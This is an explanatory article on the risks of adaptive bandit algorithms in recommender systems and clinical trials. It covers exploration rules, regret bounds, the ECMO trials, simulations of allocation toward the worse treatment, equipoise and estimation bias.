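# Risks of adaptive bandit algorithms in recommendation and clinical trials, and what human oversight can guarantee

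## How bandit algorithms allocate users and patients

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose quality is unknown at the start, and shifts its choices as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts can learn about a machine only by putting coins into it. Statisticians first studied the problem for clinical trials, where the treatments correspond to the machines and the patients to the coins. Websites and apps now use the same algorithms far more often than trials do, to pick advertisements, page layouts and recommendations.

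A bandit algorithm can learn which option is worse only by giving it to some users or patients. It can also settle on a bad option by chance, or because nobody measures the harm. How much people can limit these risks depends on where in the allocation process they intervene.

Spotify's Home page, which mixes music with podcasts for more than 600 million users, is a typical recommender. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm that sets the mix, which Spotify had deployed by March 2025. When a user opens the page, the system uses data about them (past listening, country, device, time of day) to pick a target mix from a finite list, then fills the page to match. It records a 1 if the user streams anything from the page and a 0 otherwise. A neural network trained on two weeks of these records estimates, for each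 mix, the chance that the user will stream something. The system picks the mix with the highest estimate, except in 1.5% of cases, when it picks one at random.

*Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)* is the protocol for a trial of treatments for the lingering illness that can follow COVID-19. Staff screen each patient for eligibility, and a database then assigns a treatment at random. The odds are even until the first 150 patients have reached day 56. After that, the odds change at regular intervals in favour of the treatment that is doing better, within limits that preserve the trial's power (its ability to detect a real difference). Trialists call this response-adaptive randomization. The traditional method, equal randomization, keeps the odds even throughout.

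The same terms describe both systems. Each option is called an *arm*. In Spotify's system an arm is a mix of content, and in RAPID it is a treatment. The *reward* is the measured result that the algorithm is designed to increase, such as a stream or a recovery. *Exploitation* means choosing the arm that currently looks best, and *exploration* means choosing another arm to learn about it. An arm's *allocation probability* is the chance that the next person gets it.

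*Regret* is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write its average value after $n$ people as

$$R_n = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)],$$

where $T_i(n)$ is the number of people who got arm $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. If the best treatment cures 35% of patients and the other cures 25%, the gap is 0.1, and every ten patients on the worse treatment cost one cure on average.

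### Three rules for choosing

A greedy algorithm gives each user or patient the option, or arm, that has done best so far, and it can get stuck on an inferior one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated this algorithm ten thousand times on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and in some runs it never found the best arm. Two early successes on the worst arm can cause this. They raise its estimated success rate above the untried arms' starting estimate of 0.5, and because the arm succeeds 70% of the time, its estimate can stay above 0.5 and the algorithm keeps choosing it.

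The tutorial uses another example, with three banner ads, to show how the remedies differ. The first ad has drawn 600 clicks in 1,000 showings, the second 400 in 1,000, and the third 2 in 5. The second ad is almost certainly worse than the first. The third might be better, but five showings are too few to tell, and a greedy rule will hardly ever show it again.

*Epsilon-greedy*, the rule Spotify uses, exploits with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random. In its textbook form the random pick is uniform, so the hopeless second ad gets as many exploratory showings as the uncertain third. Feijer and colleagues found that uniform picks often produced pages too far from the user's tastes, and that picks clustered around each person's listening history gave better results. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, exploration never stops. With two arms, uniform picks and the 1.5% rate, about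 7,500 people in every million would get the worse arm however much the system had already learned. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink over time fixes this in theory, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain, but the right schedule depends on the gap between the arms, which nobody knows beforehand.

*Upper confidence bound* rules, or UCB, put a number on the uncertainty. Each arm gets a score, its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm gathers data, and the next person gets the arm with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1 the score of arm $i$ at step $t$ is

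$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2\,T_i}},$$

with $\hat\mu_i$ the observed average, $T_i$ the number of times the arm has come up, and $\alpha$ a setting that controls how much the rule explores. With $\alpha = 3$ the three ads score about 0.71, 0.51 and 1.91. (A click rate of 1.91 is impossible, but only the ranking matters.) So the next visitor sees the third ad, and so does the one after. If its true rate is 0.4, the third ad needs about 120 showings in all before its score drops below the first ad's. UCB is deliberately optimistic, and the people who arrive during such a streak pay for the optimism.

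The third rule, *Thompson sampling*, is the oldest. In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each patient's treatment at random, with the chance of each treatment equal to the probability that it is the better one, given the data so far. He hoped this would save "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment" (quoted in Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*).

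Suppose 3 of 10 patients have recovered on treatment A and 5 of 10 on treatment B. Thompson sampling starts from a prior, a statement of what the success rates might be before any data. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Updating it on the data gives a beta distribution for each treatment, a curve over its plausible success rates, and the update is simple counting: start both parameters at 1, then add the successes to the first and the failures to the second. Treatment A gets Beta(4, 8), centred on 0.33, and B gets Beta(6, 6), centred on 0.5. The curves overlap a good deal. Thompson's formula for the chance that B's true rate $p_B$ exceeds A's, with $r$ successes and $s$ failures among the $n$ patients on each treatment, is

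$$P(p_B > p_A) = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{r_B} \binom{r_A+r_B-j}{r_A}\binom{s_A+s_B+1+j}{s_A}}{\binom{n_A+n_B+2}{n_A+1}} = \frac{568{,}932}{705{,}432} \approx 0.81.$$

The next patient therefore gets B with probability 0.81 and A with probability 0.19. If the patient gets B and recovers, B's record becomes 6 recoveries in 11 patients and its allocation probability rises to 0.86. If the patient gets B and does not recover, the record becomes 5 in 11 and the probability falls to 0.75. Software usually draws one plausible success rate at random from each curve, rather than evaluating the formula, and gives the patient the treatment with the higher draw. This method produces the same probabilities and works for any number of arms. For the three ads, Russo and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling shows the first with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never.

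Eleven points is a large difference to depend on one patient's outcome, and early in a trial an unlucky run can tilt the allocation toward the worse treatment. In 2007 the statisticians Thall and Wathen proposed a damped version of Thompson's rule, which raises each arm's probability of being best to a power $\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives equal randomization, $\tau = 1$ gives Thompson's rule, and $\tau = 1/2$ lowers the 0.81 above to 0.67. *The AuTOMATIC trial*, which tested text-message reminders for childhood vaccination, also used a square root in its allocation weights.

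Another reason to prefer Thompson sampling in a trial is that UCB is deterministic. A doctor who knew the data could work out which treatment UCB would assign next and, perhaps without meaning to, steer particular patients toward or away from it. Randomization exists largely to prevent that. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore applies the term "response-adaptive randomization" only to procedures that give every patient a nonzero probability of receiving each treatment, which excludes UCB.

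### What a contextual bandit adds

The rules so far look for one arm that is best for everybody. A contextual bandit looks for the best arm given information about the person. Spotify's system, for example, can favour podcasts for a user on a weekday morning and music for the same user at night. LinUCB, a contextual form of the upper confidence bound method, predicts the reward as a weighted sum of the person's features and adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) covers a test in which LinUCB chose among five push messages, with 10% of choices made purely at random. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports on a contextual bandit that an online retailer uses to select and order the top seven recommendation modules on a page.

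Some trials use an equivalent method, in which allocation depends on patients' characteristics as well as on earlier outcomes, but this is less common. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 trials designed with response-adaptive randomization and found that 11 adjusted the allocation for patient characteristics and 15 adapted it within subgroups. I-SPY2, a long-running breast cancer trial described in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2026), now matches therapies to the subtype of a patient's tumour.

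Using context takes more data, because the algorithm has to explore separately for each kind of person unless the model can carry over what it learns from one kind to another. A streaming service has enough users for this, but a trial that splits 200 patients into four equal subgroups has only 50 in each.

### The unavoidable cost of learning

Better algorithms explore less wastefully, but none can avoid exploring. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a floor under the cost. Any algorithm that performs well whatever the true success rates turn out to be must, in the long run, give each worse arm to a number of people that grows at least with the logarithm of the total. The number is larger the harder the worse arm is to tell from the best one. For success-or-failure outcomes,

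$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}{\ln n} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x\ln(x/y) + (1-x)\ln\bigl((1-x)/(1-y)\bigr),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the success rate of the worse arm and $\mu^*$ that of the best. The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one outcome carries, on average, that the rate is $x$ and not $y$, when $x$ is the true one.

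The theorem needs the condition "whatever the true success rates turn out to be" because a rule that always gives B has no regret if B happens to be best. The theorem excludes such rules by requiring that, for every possible set of rates, the number of people on any worse arm grow more slowly than every positive power of $n$.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof compares the real world, where A is worse than B, with a hypothetical one where A's rate is slightly above B's and everything else is the same. An algorithm that has given A to only a few people has data that could easily have come from either world. If it abandons A on that evidence, it does well in the real world, but in the hypothetical one it withholds the best treatment from nearly everyone. To keep the chance of that mistake to about one in $n$, it needs roughly $\ln n$ units of evidence about A, and each patient on A supplies kl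 units.

If the two options have success rates of 0.25 and 0.35, kl is about 0.0232. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing it by kl gives 595. A good algorithm serving a million people therefore gives the worse option to roughly 600 of them, which means about 60 fewer successes than if everyone got the better one. An even split would give the worse option to 500,000 people and lose 50,000 successes. For UCB, with the same setting of $\alpha = 3$, the proven upper bound is about 8,300 people on the worse option, which is fourteen times the lower bound of 595 but under one percent of the million.

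These figures are the strongest argument for bandit algorithms, but the bound is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the number of people grows without limit and guarantees nothing at any particular size. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) proved in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret goes through three phases. At first the algorithm has too little data to tell the arms apart, so it spreads people almost evenly, and regret grows nearly in proportion to their number. After a transition phase, regret grows logarithmically, but they note that applications may often never reach this last phase, especially with many arms. In one of their simulations, the regret of Thompson sampling stayed well below the asymptotic lower bound at every horizon they plotted.

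The formula breaks down at the size of a real trial. For 245 patients instead of a million, it gives 237 on the worse treatment, while a coin toss would put about 122 there. The dramatic saving at a million people depends on large numbers, and most or all of an ordinary-sized trial takes place in the early phases.

### Users are not patients

The trials with results that Wilson and colleagues found had a median size of 245 people. Spotify's page reaches over two million times as many. Villar and Jacko draw the same contrast in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, where they note that digital marketers can test options on millions of users at negligible cost, while patients are expensive to recruit and testing on them raises ethical difficulties.

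Recommenders and trials also differ in how quickly feedback arrives. A recommender receives a click or a stream within the session. In the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, the median wait for the main outcome was 56 days, with a range from half an hour to three years. Most of the theory assumes that each outcome is known before the next person arrives. A trial with a two-month wait has to allocate many patients using old information, so trials adapt in batches, at planned interim analyses. It is therefore misleading to describe most trials as "continuously learning", although the description is fair for recommenders. Of the 33 trials for which the reviewers could establish the number of interim analyses, 14 had five or fewer.

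A bad choice also usually does more harm in a clinical trial than in a recommender. A listener can skip a podcast they dislike, but a patient who gets the less effective cancer drug may not have a second chance. There are exceptions, since some content does lasting harm and some trials only test the wording of a text message. This difference in harm explains why the two fields handle consent so differently. Trial participants normally give informed consent after being told that chance will decide their treatment. Users of a recommender accept general terms of service and cannot see which items are there for exploration.

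Recommenders and trials differ most in their purpose. A recommender is built to collect reward, so little is lost if it never establishes which of two similar arms is better, whereas a trial must reach a conclusion that doctors and regulators can rely on for patients who are not in it. Villar and Jacko call these two aims earning and learning and show that they conflict, because identifying the best treatment requires giving some patients the others. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* reports that adaptive allocation can raise an individual participant's chance of a good outcome but require a larger trial on average. This is one reason the method remains rare in clinical trials, where it originated. Robertson and colleagues contrast its "incredibly high" popularity in machine learning with a debate among trial statisticians that has gone on since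 1933, with some still advising colleagues never to use it.

### The order of events, and where people can act

A deployed system, whether it serves users or patients, runs through the same loop.

1. People assemble the *candidate pool*, the set of arms from which the algorithm may choose, and decide what will count as reward. The AuTOMATIC trial's pool held twelve versions of a reminder and the option of sending none. Pools change: advertisers add and withdraw ads, and some trials add or drop treatments along the way.

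2. A *filter* removes options that are unsuitable, for everyone or for this person. In a recommender this is a pre-release check by reviewers or software, and in RAPID it is eligibility screening. Russo and colleagues show that Thompson sampling needs almost no change to work with a restricted set, since it simply picks the highest draw among the options that remain. Anything the filter misses stays within reach of exploration.

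3. The algorithm computes the allocation probabilities and makes the choice. Designers can constrain it in advance, for instance by *clipping*, which keeps every probability between a fixed minimum and maximum. The AuTOMATIC trial held the no-reminder group at one fifth. Where the system allows an *override*, a person can also replace an individual choice.

4. The outcome arrives, after seconds or months, and the system records the part of it that the reward measures.

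5. The algorithm updates its estimates and the loop begins again. In a trial the update usually coincides with an interim analysis, at which a *monitoring committee*, an independent group that sees the results by treatment, can recommend changing the trial or stopping it.

People also decide whether to start the loop. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* explains that a contextual bandit is a product feature whose worth must be shown in a separate experiment. Feijer and colleagues ran one before launch, comparing their system with a method based on each user's last 90 days of listening. With their system, users started 3.9% more streams per item shown, and 36.6% more for podcasts. *AutoLR* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents propose and try out changes to a recommender, but humans still have authority over live tests and full release.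 The counterpart in clinical trials is the protocol, which fixes the adaptation rule before the first patient enrols. Nearly all the trials in Wilson and colleagues' review also began with a burn-in, a period of fixed allocation before any adaptation, which typically included a fifth of the planned patients.

Where people can practically intervene depends on scale. In a trial, staff meet every patient, and a doctor can take a patient off a treatment that is doing harm. Nobody can review individual allocations for 600 million users, so the people who run a recommender have to act mostly on the pool, the reward, the limits and the decision to launch, and judge the result from aggregate figures.

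## How adaptive allocation can send more patients to the worse treatment

Adaptive allocation can give most of a trial's patients the worse treatment because it starts shifting the odds of assignment after very few outcomes. A few unlucky results can make the better treatment look bad, so fewer of the next patients get it. The trial is then slow to collect the results that would reveal the mistake.

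Suppose treatment A cures 25% of patients and treatment B cures 35%, and the first six patients are split evenly between them. Two of the three patients on A recover, and none of the three on B do. This result occurs in about one trial in 26. Thompson sampling, starting from uniform priors, would now assign the next patient to B with probability 0.07. If the next 13 patients all get A and three of them recover, A's record falls to 5 in 16, much closer to its true rate, and B's probability rises to 0.23.

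B's record, however, is still 0 recoveries in 3 patients. Even if A's recovery rate were known exactly, B's probability would rise only to 0.32, although B is the better treatment. Only results from more patients on B can correct its record, and few patients are being assigned to it. A recovery in the next patient on B would raise B's probability from 0.23 to 0.48, but B fails 65% of the time, and a failure would lower it to 0.17.

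An unlucky run on the better treatment can have lasting effects because the algorithm then assigns fewer patients to it, leaving fewer outcomes to correct the estimate. A lucky run on the worse treatment does less lasting damage, since more patients receive that treatment and their outcomes soon bring the estimate down. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, describe a trial that keeps favoring the worse treatment as "stuck", the word they also use for greedy algorithms. Thompson sampling never cuts an arm off completely, so it would recover eventually, but a trial of 200 patients may end first.

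### The 1985 ECMO trial

The best-known adaptive trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns with failing lungs. ECMO pumps a baby's blood through an artificial lung and back into the body. Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan had already helped try it on 55 babies who were close to death. Of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg, 28 survived.

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues wanted a randomized comparison of ECMO with conventional treatment (ventilators and drugs), but did not want to withhold ECMO from every second baby. Their Michigan trial, reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), therefore used a rule called *randomized play-the-winner*, which no clinical study had used before. The rule works like drawing coloured balls from an urn. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign the treatment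 it stands for, and put it back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies. The urn started with one ball of each kind. The team planned to stop drawing once they had added ten balls of one kind, and then give every baby the treatment with the better results.

To enter, a baby had to have at least an 80% risk of dying despite the best conventional care. Twelve babies entered between October 1982 and April 1984.

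| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% | ECMO | Survived |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 86% | ECMO | Survived |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 88% | ECMO | Survived |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 89% | ECMO | Survived |
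| 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |
| 11 and 12 | – | – | No draw | ECMO | Survived |

The second baby's death counted in favour of ECMO just as a survival on ECMO would have, so the odds reached three to one after only two babies. After the tenth baby the urn held eleven ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and drawing stopped. The final count was 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and one death out of one on conventional treatment. ("Survived" here means that the baby left hospital. Three of the 11 had died by the time the results appeared.)

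Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Few critics accepted the comparison, because only one baby had received conventional treatment, and that baby was the most severely ill of the twelve. The team argued that conventional treatment had nearly always failed such babies in the past, but did not publish the records. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

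The trial's design made a near-empty control group fairly likely. The investigators expected about 90% of babies to survive on ECMO and 10% on conventional treatment. In the extreme case, where every ECMO baby survives and every control baby dies, each outcome adds an ECMO ball, so the odds of drawing ECMO rise in the same way whichever treatment each baby gets. On average, two of the first ten babies then get conventional treatment, and the chance that at most one does is 36%. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that they should have started with two or three of each.

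Starting with only one pair of balls also exposed the trial to an error in the other direction. Nearly a third of the larger babies in the earlier ECMO work had died. If the first baby in the trial had died, that one death would have cut the second baby's chance of ECMO from one half to one third.

### The second trial

Doctors at two Boston hospitals thought the Michigan results too weak to justify routine use of an invasive treatment that might cause brain haemorrhage. But they had reason to expect a large benefit, because 11 of the 13 babies they had treated conventionally for severe disease in 1982 and 1983 had died. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes the trial they designed in response. The trial would randomise babies equally between the two treatments, in blocks of four, until one treatment had four deaths. Every baby after that would get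 the other treatment, until that treatment had either 28 survivors or four deaths.

Randomization began in February 1986 and stopped after 19 babies. Four of the ten on conventional treatment died, while all nine on ECMO survived. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 of them survived.

Conventional treatment did much better than the hospitals' records had suggested. The planners had assumed that 20% of the babies would survive, and 60% did. The gap could be due to chance, since both groups were small, and the doctors had selected the 13 earlier cases because they were severe. It still shows why critics of the Michigan trial would not use past mortality in place of missing controls. The better survival also prolonged the randomized phase, because at 80% mortality the fourth death would have come after about five control babies.

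The trial drew criticism from both sides. Some of Ware's colleagues thought randomization should have continued, because four deaths against none is weak evidence. If the treatments were equally good, a difference at least that large would still arise about 5% of the time. Ware replied with a Bayesian calculation that started with equal probabilities of ECMO being better, worse or no different. After 19 babies, the probability that ECMO was worse had fallen to 1%, and Ware thought it hard to defend assigning another baby to conventional treatment on those odds.

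In *Comment*, a response printed with Ware's article, Berry argued that randomizing babies to conventional treatment was unethical because the historical evidence for ECMO was already stronger than anything the Boston trial could add. Philosophers of medicine later took up the same question. According to *The Parachute Problem*, Robert Truog considered it indefensible to deny control babies a treatment that might save them. John Worrall argued only that a further trial is unethical if the existing evidence is already sufficient, and did not say whether it was.

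Both trials sought consent only from parents whose babies were assigned to ECMO. This spared the other parents a frightening discussion of surgery their child would not get, but it also meant they did not know their child was in an experiment. Ware admitted that this raised difficult questions.

The value of ECMO was still disputed in 1996, when the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group wrote in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* that experts interpreted the evidence differently. The group's nationwide trial compared referral for ECMO with conventional care and measured survival to one year without severe disability. Pawel and Held (2026), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, note that later trials confirmed that ECMO works and that it is now standard treatment.

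The Michigan urn had therefore sent nearly all the babies to the better treatment. But its results convinced few people, so doctors then gave conventional treatment to ten babies in Boston and more in Britain to be sure. The Michigan trial also damaged the method's reputation. Robertson and colleagues report that trialists rarely used response-adaptive randomization for the next 20 years. One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same kind of urn but began with fixed odds to guarantee enough control patients.

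### How often the odds favour the worse treatment

Statisticians simulate thousands of trials to estimate how often adaptive allocation sends more patients to the worse treatment, because a single trial cannot show this. Thall, Fox and Wathen simulated trials of up to 200 patients comparing two treatments with true success rates of 0.25 and 0.35. With Thompson sampling, the better treatment got 66 more patients than the other on average. But in 14% of the simulated trials, the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one. Assigning the first 20 patients with equal probability reduced this figure to 8%. Robertson and colleagues report that the risk reached 43% in some of the settings Thall's group tried.

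In reply, Robertson and colleagues simulated several allocation rules. They turned off early stopping, which Thall's group had allowed, so the results would reflect the allocation rule alone. The table gives their results for four of the rules, again with success rates of 0.25 and 0.35. "Large wrong-way imbalance" means the worse treatment gets more patients than the better one by over a tenth of the trial's size (20 patients in a trial of 200, or 65 in a trial of 654).

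| Rule | Patients in trial | Average lead of better treatment, in patients (middle 95% of trials) | Large wrong-way imbalance | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization, coin toss | 200 | 0 (−28 to 28) | 6.9% | 60 |
| Equal randomization, in blocks | 200 | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 200 | 14 (−16 to 44) | 1.1% | 61 |
| Thompson sampling | 200 | 95 (−182 to 190) | 13.7% | 65 |
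| Equal randomization, coin toss | 654 | 0 (−50 to 50) | 0.5% | 196 |
| Equal randomization, in blocks | 654 | 0 | 0% | 196 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 654 | 46 (−8 to 100) | 0.0% | 199 |
| Thompson sampling | 654 | 461 (−356 to 640) | 4.2% | 220 |

Robertson and colleagues rightly note that the danger depends on the allocation rule. The urn that became notorious after the ECMO trial is among the safest here, because it responds to failures as well as successes. Every failure on the favoured treatment adds a ball for the other one, so the urn cannot stay lopsided for long when both treatments fail often. This also limits its benefit. In the long run it assigns 0.75/(0.75 + 0.65), or 54%, of patients to the better treatment, and it gains about one extra success in 200 patients. The urn became extreme in the Michigan trial because nearly every outcome favoured the same treatment.

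Their other defence is that coin tosses also produce imbalances, so Thompson sampling's 13.7% should be compared with 6.9%, not zero. This is less convincing, because a trial can avoid chance imbalance entirely by randomizing in blocks, as the Boston trial did and as Thall's group did in its own comparison. The two percentages also cover imbalances of very different sizes. When a coin-toss trial of 200 patients gives too many of them the worse treatment, the split is typically something like 112 to 88. In the worst 2.5% of Thompson sampling trials, at least 191 of the 200 patients get the worse treatment.

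On average, though, Thompson sampling is better for the patients in the trial. It yields 65 successes, compared with 60 under equal randomization and 70 if every patient received the better treatment, so it achieves half of the possible gain. Someone planning a trial needs to consider both this average and the risk of sending more patients to the worse treatment, which the average doesn't show.

Thompson sampling does better in larger trials. Robertson and colleagues chose 654 patients because equal randomization needs about that many to detect this difference 80% of the time. At that size, Thompson sampling achieves 24 of the 33 possible extra successes, and the chance of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment falls to 4.2%. But in the worst 2.5% of trials, at least 505 patients still get the worse treatment. A typical adaptive trial has about 245 patients, which is much closer to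 the smaller size.

A larger difference between the treatments lowers the risk of a large imbalance toward the worse one even further. With 200 patients and success rates of 0.25 and 0.45, Thompson sampling was less likely to produce such an imbalance than assigning patients by coin toss. Once the better treatment's success rate passed about 0.4, the same was true of every adaptive rule that Robertson and colleagues plotted. Pawel and Held found a similar pattern in their simulations.

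The risk is therefore highest when the treatments are nearly equal, which is also when a mistake does the least harm. With success rates of 0.25 and 0.26, giving the worse treatment to 150 of 200 patients instead of 100 leads to half a success fewer on average. With rates of 0.25 and 0.35, it leads to five fewer. If the treatments are exactly equal, Thompson sampling does not settle on an equal split. Pawel and Held show that its allocation probability for either treatment can end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, however many patients enrol. This does not make patients worse off on the measured outcome, but a lopsided allocation is then no sign that one treatment is better.

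Moderate differences between treatments are the most worrying. A treatment that cures one more patient in ten is well worth having, but in a trial of 200 patients, that difference is small enough that Thompson sampling can fail to favor the better treatment. Damped versions of the rule lower this risk but give up some of the benefit of adaptive allocation.

These simulations also assume that staff enter every patient's data correctly. Thall and colleagues describe a trial of two drug regimens for sarcoma, a cancer of the soft tissues, in which a patient's odds of being assigned each regimen depended on the type of tumour and on whether the patient had received pelvic radiotherapy. Staff entered these details wrongly for many patients, which changed the odds substantially in two of the four subgroups. The wrong odds still favoured the better regimen every time, but only because that regimen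 turned out to be better in all four subgroups, which Thall and colleagues call "sheer luck".

### The dispute over unequal odds

Supporters of adaptive allocation argue that a trial has duties to its participants. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* defends the method on these grounds. It cites Meurer and colleagues, who argue that many people join a trial hoping to benefit, even when researchers repeatedly warn them that they may not, so trials should try to make that hope more realistic.

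The simulations support this argument, at least on average. In the 200-patient example, a patient has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment under equal randomization and about a 74% chance under Thompson sampling, even with the stuck trials included. The patient's chance of a successful outcome rises from 30% to about 32%. A patient who cares only about their own prospects should therefore prefer the adaptive trial. A hospital or an ethics committee might still object to the wrong-way risk, because it would have to answer for a trial in which 191 people got the worse drug. The benefit is also uneven, since the first patients to enrol have roughly even odds of getting the better treatment, while later patients gain from the earlier patients' results.

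Patients outside the trial, however, need it to give a clear answer. The 1976 paper *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation of each patient* presents this conflict as a paradox. Any trial that shows one treatment to be better would have shown it almost as well if the last patient on the inferior treatment had received the other one, so that last assignment is hard to justify. The same reasoning then applies to the patient before, and so on back to the start, until no trial can produce an answer. Protecting each patient in turn would therefore harm later patients. The paper's practical solution is to keep the results from doctors while the trial is running.

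The weight given to later patients should depend partly on how many there are. Robertson and colleagues define a trial's *patient horizon* as everyone who stands to benefit from its conclusion, whether inside or outside the trial. For coronary artery disease, nearly all of these people are outside the trial, but for a rare childhood cancer, many may be in it.

In the 200-patient example, suppose 10,000 later patients will get whichever treatment the trial favours. Picking the worse one would mean 1,000 fewer successes, so lowering the chance of the right choice by half a percentage point would cancel out Thompson sampling's five extra successes. With only 100 later patients, the chance would have to fall by 50 points. A half-point loss is plausible, since Pawel and Held found that the allocation rules that most benefit patients in the trial often have less power to detect a difference. The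 case for Thompson sampling in a two-treatment trial of this kind is therefore weak for common diseases but can be strong for rare ones.

Robertson and colleagues add that the conflict is milder in trials with several treatments, where adaptive allocation can sometimes serve both groups of patients at once. Well-known adaptive trials such as I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP, a trial in severe pneumonia, compare several treatments.

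Another objection is that adaptive allocation may violate *equipoise*, the uncertainty about which treatment is better that makes it acceptable to assign patients by chance. Strictly defined, equipoise requires an investigator to have no preference between the treatments. Odds of nine to one in favour of a treatment look like a preference, and the one patient in ten who gets the other treatment could reasonably ask why they were assigned to it.

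Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that on this strict reading unequal odds are only a partial response to the problem, because some patients still receive a treatment that seems inferior. Ware made a similar point in defence of the Boston design, which moved from even odds straight to ECMO for everyone. This avoided a long period in which a few babies would have been assigned the treatment that everybody had come to think was worse.

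The usual reply relies on a broader definition of equipoise, which the ethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987. *Clinical equipoise* exists as long as expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if individual clinicians have a preference. Robertson and colleagues point out that the experts need not be evenly split, and that an allocation probability does not represent any one person's belief. On this view, unequal odds are compatible with real uncertainty.

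That reply works for moderate odds. It is harder to accept for extreme ones, at least under Thompson sampling, where an allocation probability of 0.99 is the calculated probability that the treatment is better. Pawel and Held themselves suggest that a trial could stop then, since continuing to randomize seems unnatural. But Freedman's definition is also a reason not to stop too early. In Michigan the odds had reached ten to one by the tenth baby, and outside experts still disagreed.

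Some critics of adaptive allocation prefer even odds and planned points at which the trial can stop. Stopping early protects patients by shortening the time during which anyone gets the worse treatment. Trialists can also combine planned stopping points with adaptive allocation. *Bayesian Optimal Phase II design with optimised stopping boundaries and response-adaptive randomisation* (Fitchett, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of mid-stage drug trials in which adaptive allocation with well-timed interim analyses sent more patients to the best treatment and reduced the average size of the trial, with little loss of power.

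## How adaptive allocation can lead a trial to a false conclusion

A trial's conclusion affects far more people than the trial does. If investigators declare a useless drug effective, which statisticians call a *type I error*, later patients bear its costs and side effects and may miss a treatment that works. If investigators overlook a real benefit, doctors go on prescribing the inferior treatment. Misestimating a benefit's size also does harm, because doctors and patients weigh that estimate against the side effects.

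Adaptive allocation raises the risk of a false conclusion when statisticians analyse the results as if the odds of receiving each treatment had been fixed. The usual formulas assume that the number of patients on a treatment is unrelated to how well those patients did, but adaptive algorithms make that number depend on their results.

### Why observed success rates come out too low

Take an arm with a true success rate of 0.5. The algorithm tries it once, and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeds. Half the time the first attempt fails, and the observed rate stays at 0. A quarter of the time a success and then a failure give a rate of 0.5, and in the remaining quarter two successes give a rate of 1. The average observed rate is

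$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 0.375.$$

Each attempt still has an even chance of success. If we pooled the raw counts from a thousand such experiments, we would have about 750 successes in 1,500 attempts, which matches the true rate. The bias appears in each experiment's own average, because a run that starts badly ends before later attempts can correct it.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that every arm's observed average is, in expectation, at or below its true value for any algorithm that meets two conditions. First, other things being equal, a higher observed average must never make the algorithm drop an arm it would otherwise have chosen. Second, when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's results must not affect which of the others it picks. The expected average is strictly below the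 true value unless the number of times the algorithm chooses the arm is unrelated to the arm's own results. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all meet both conditions, as does at least one UCB rule.

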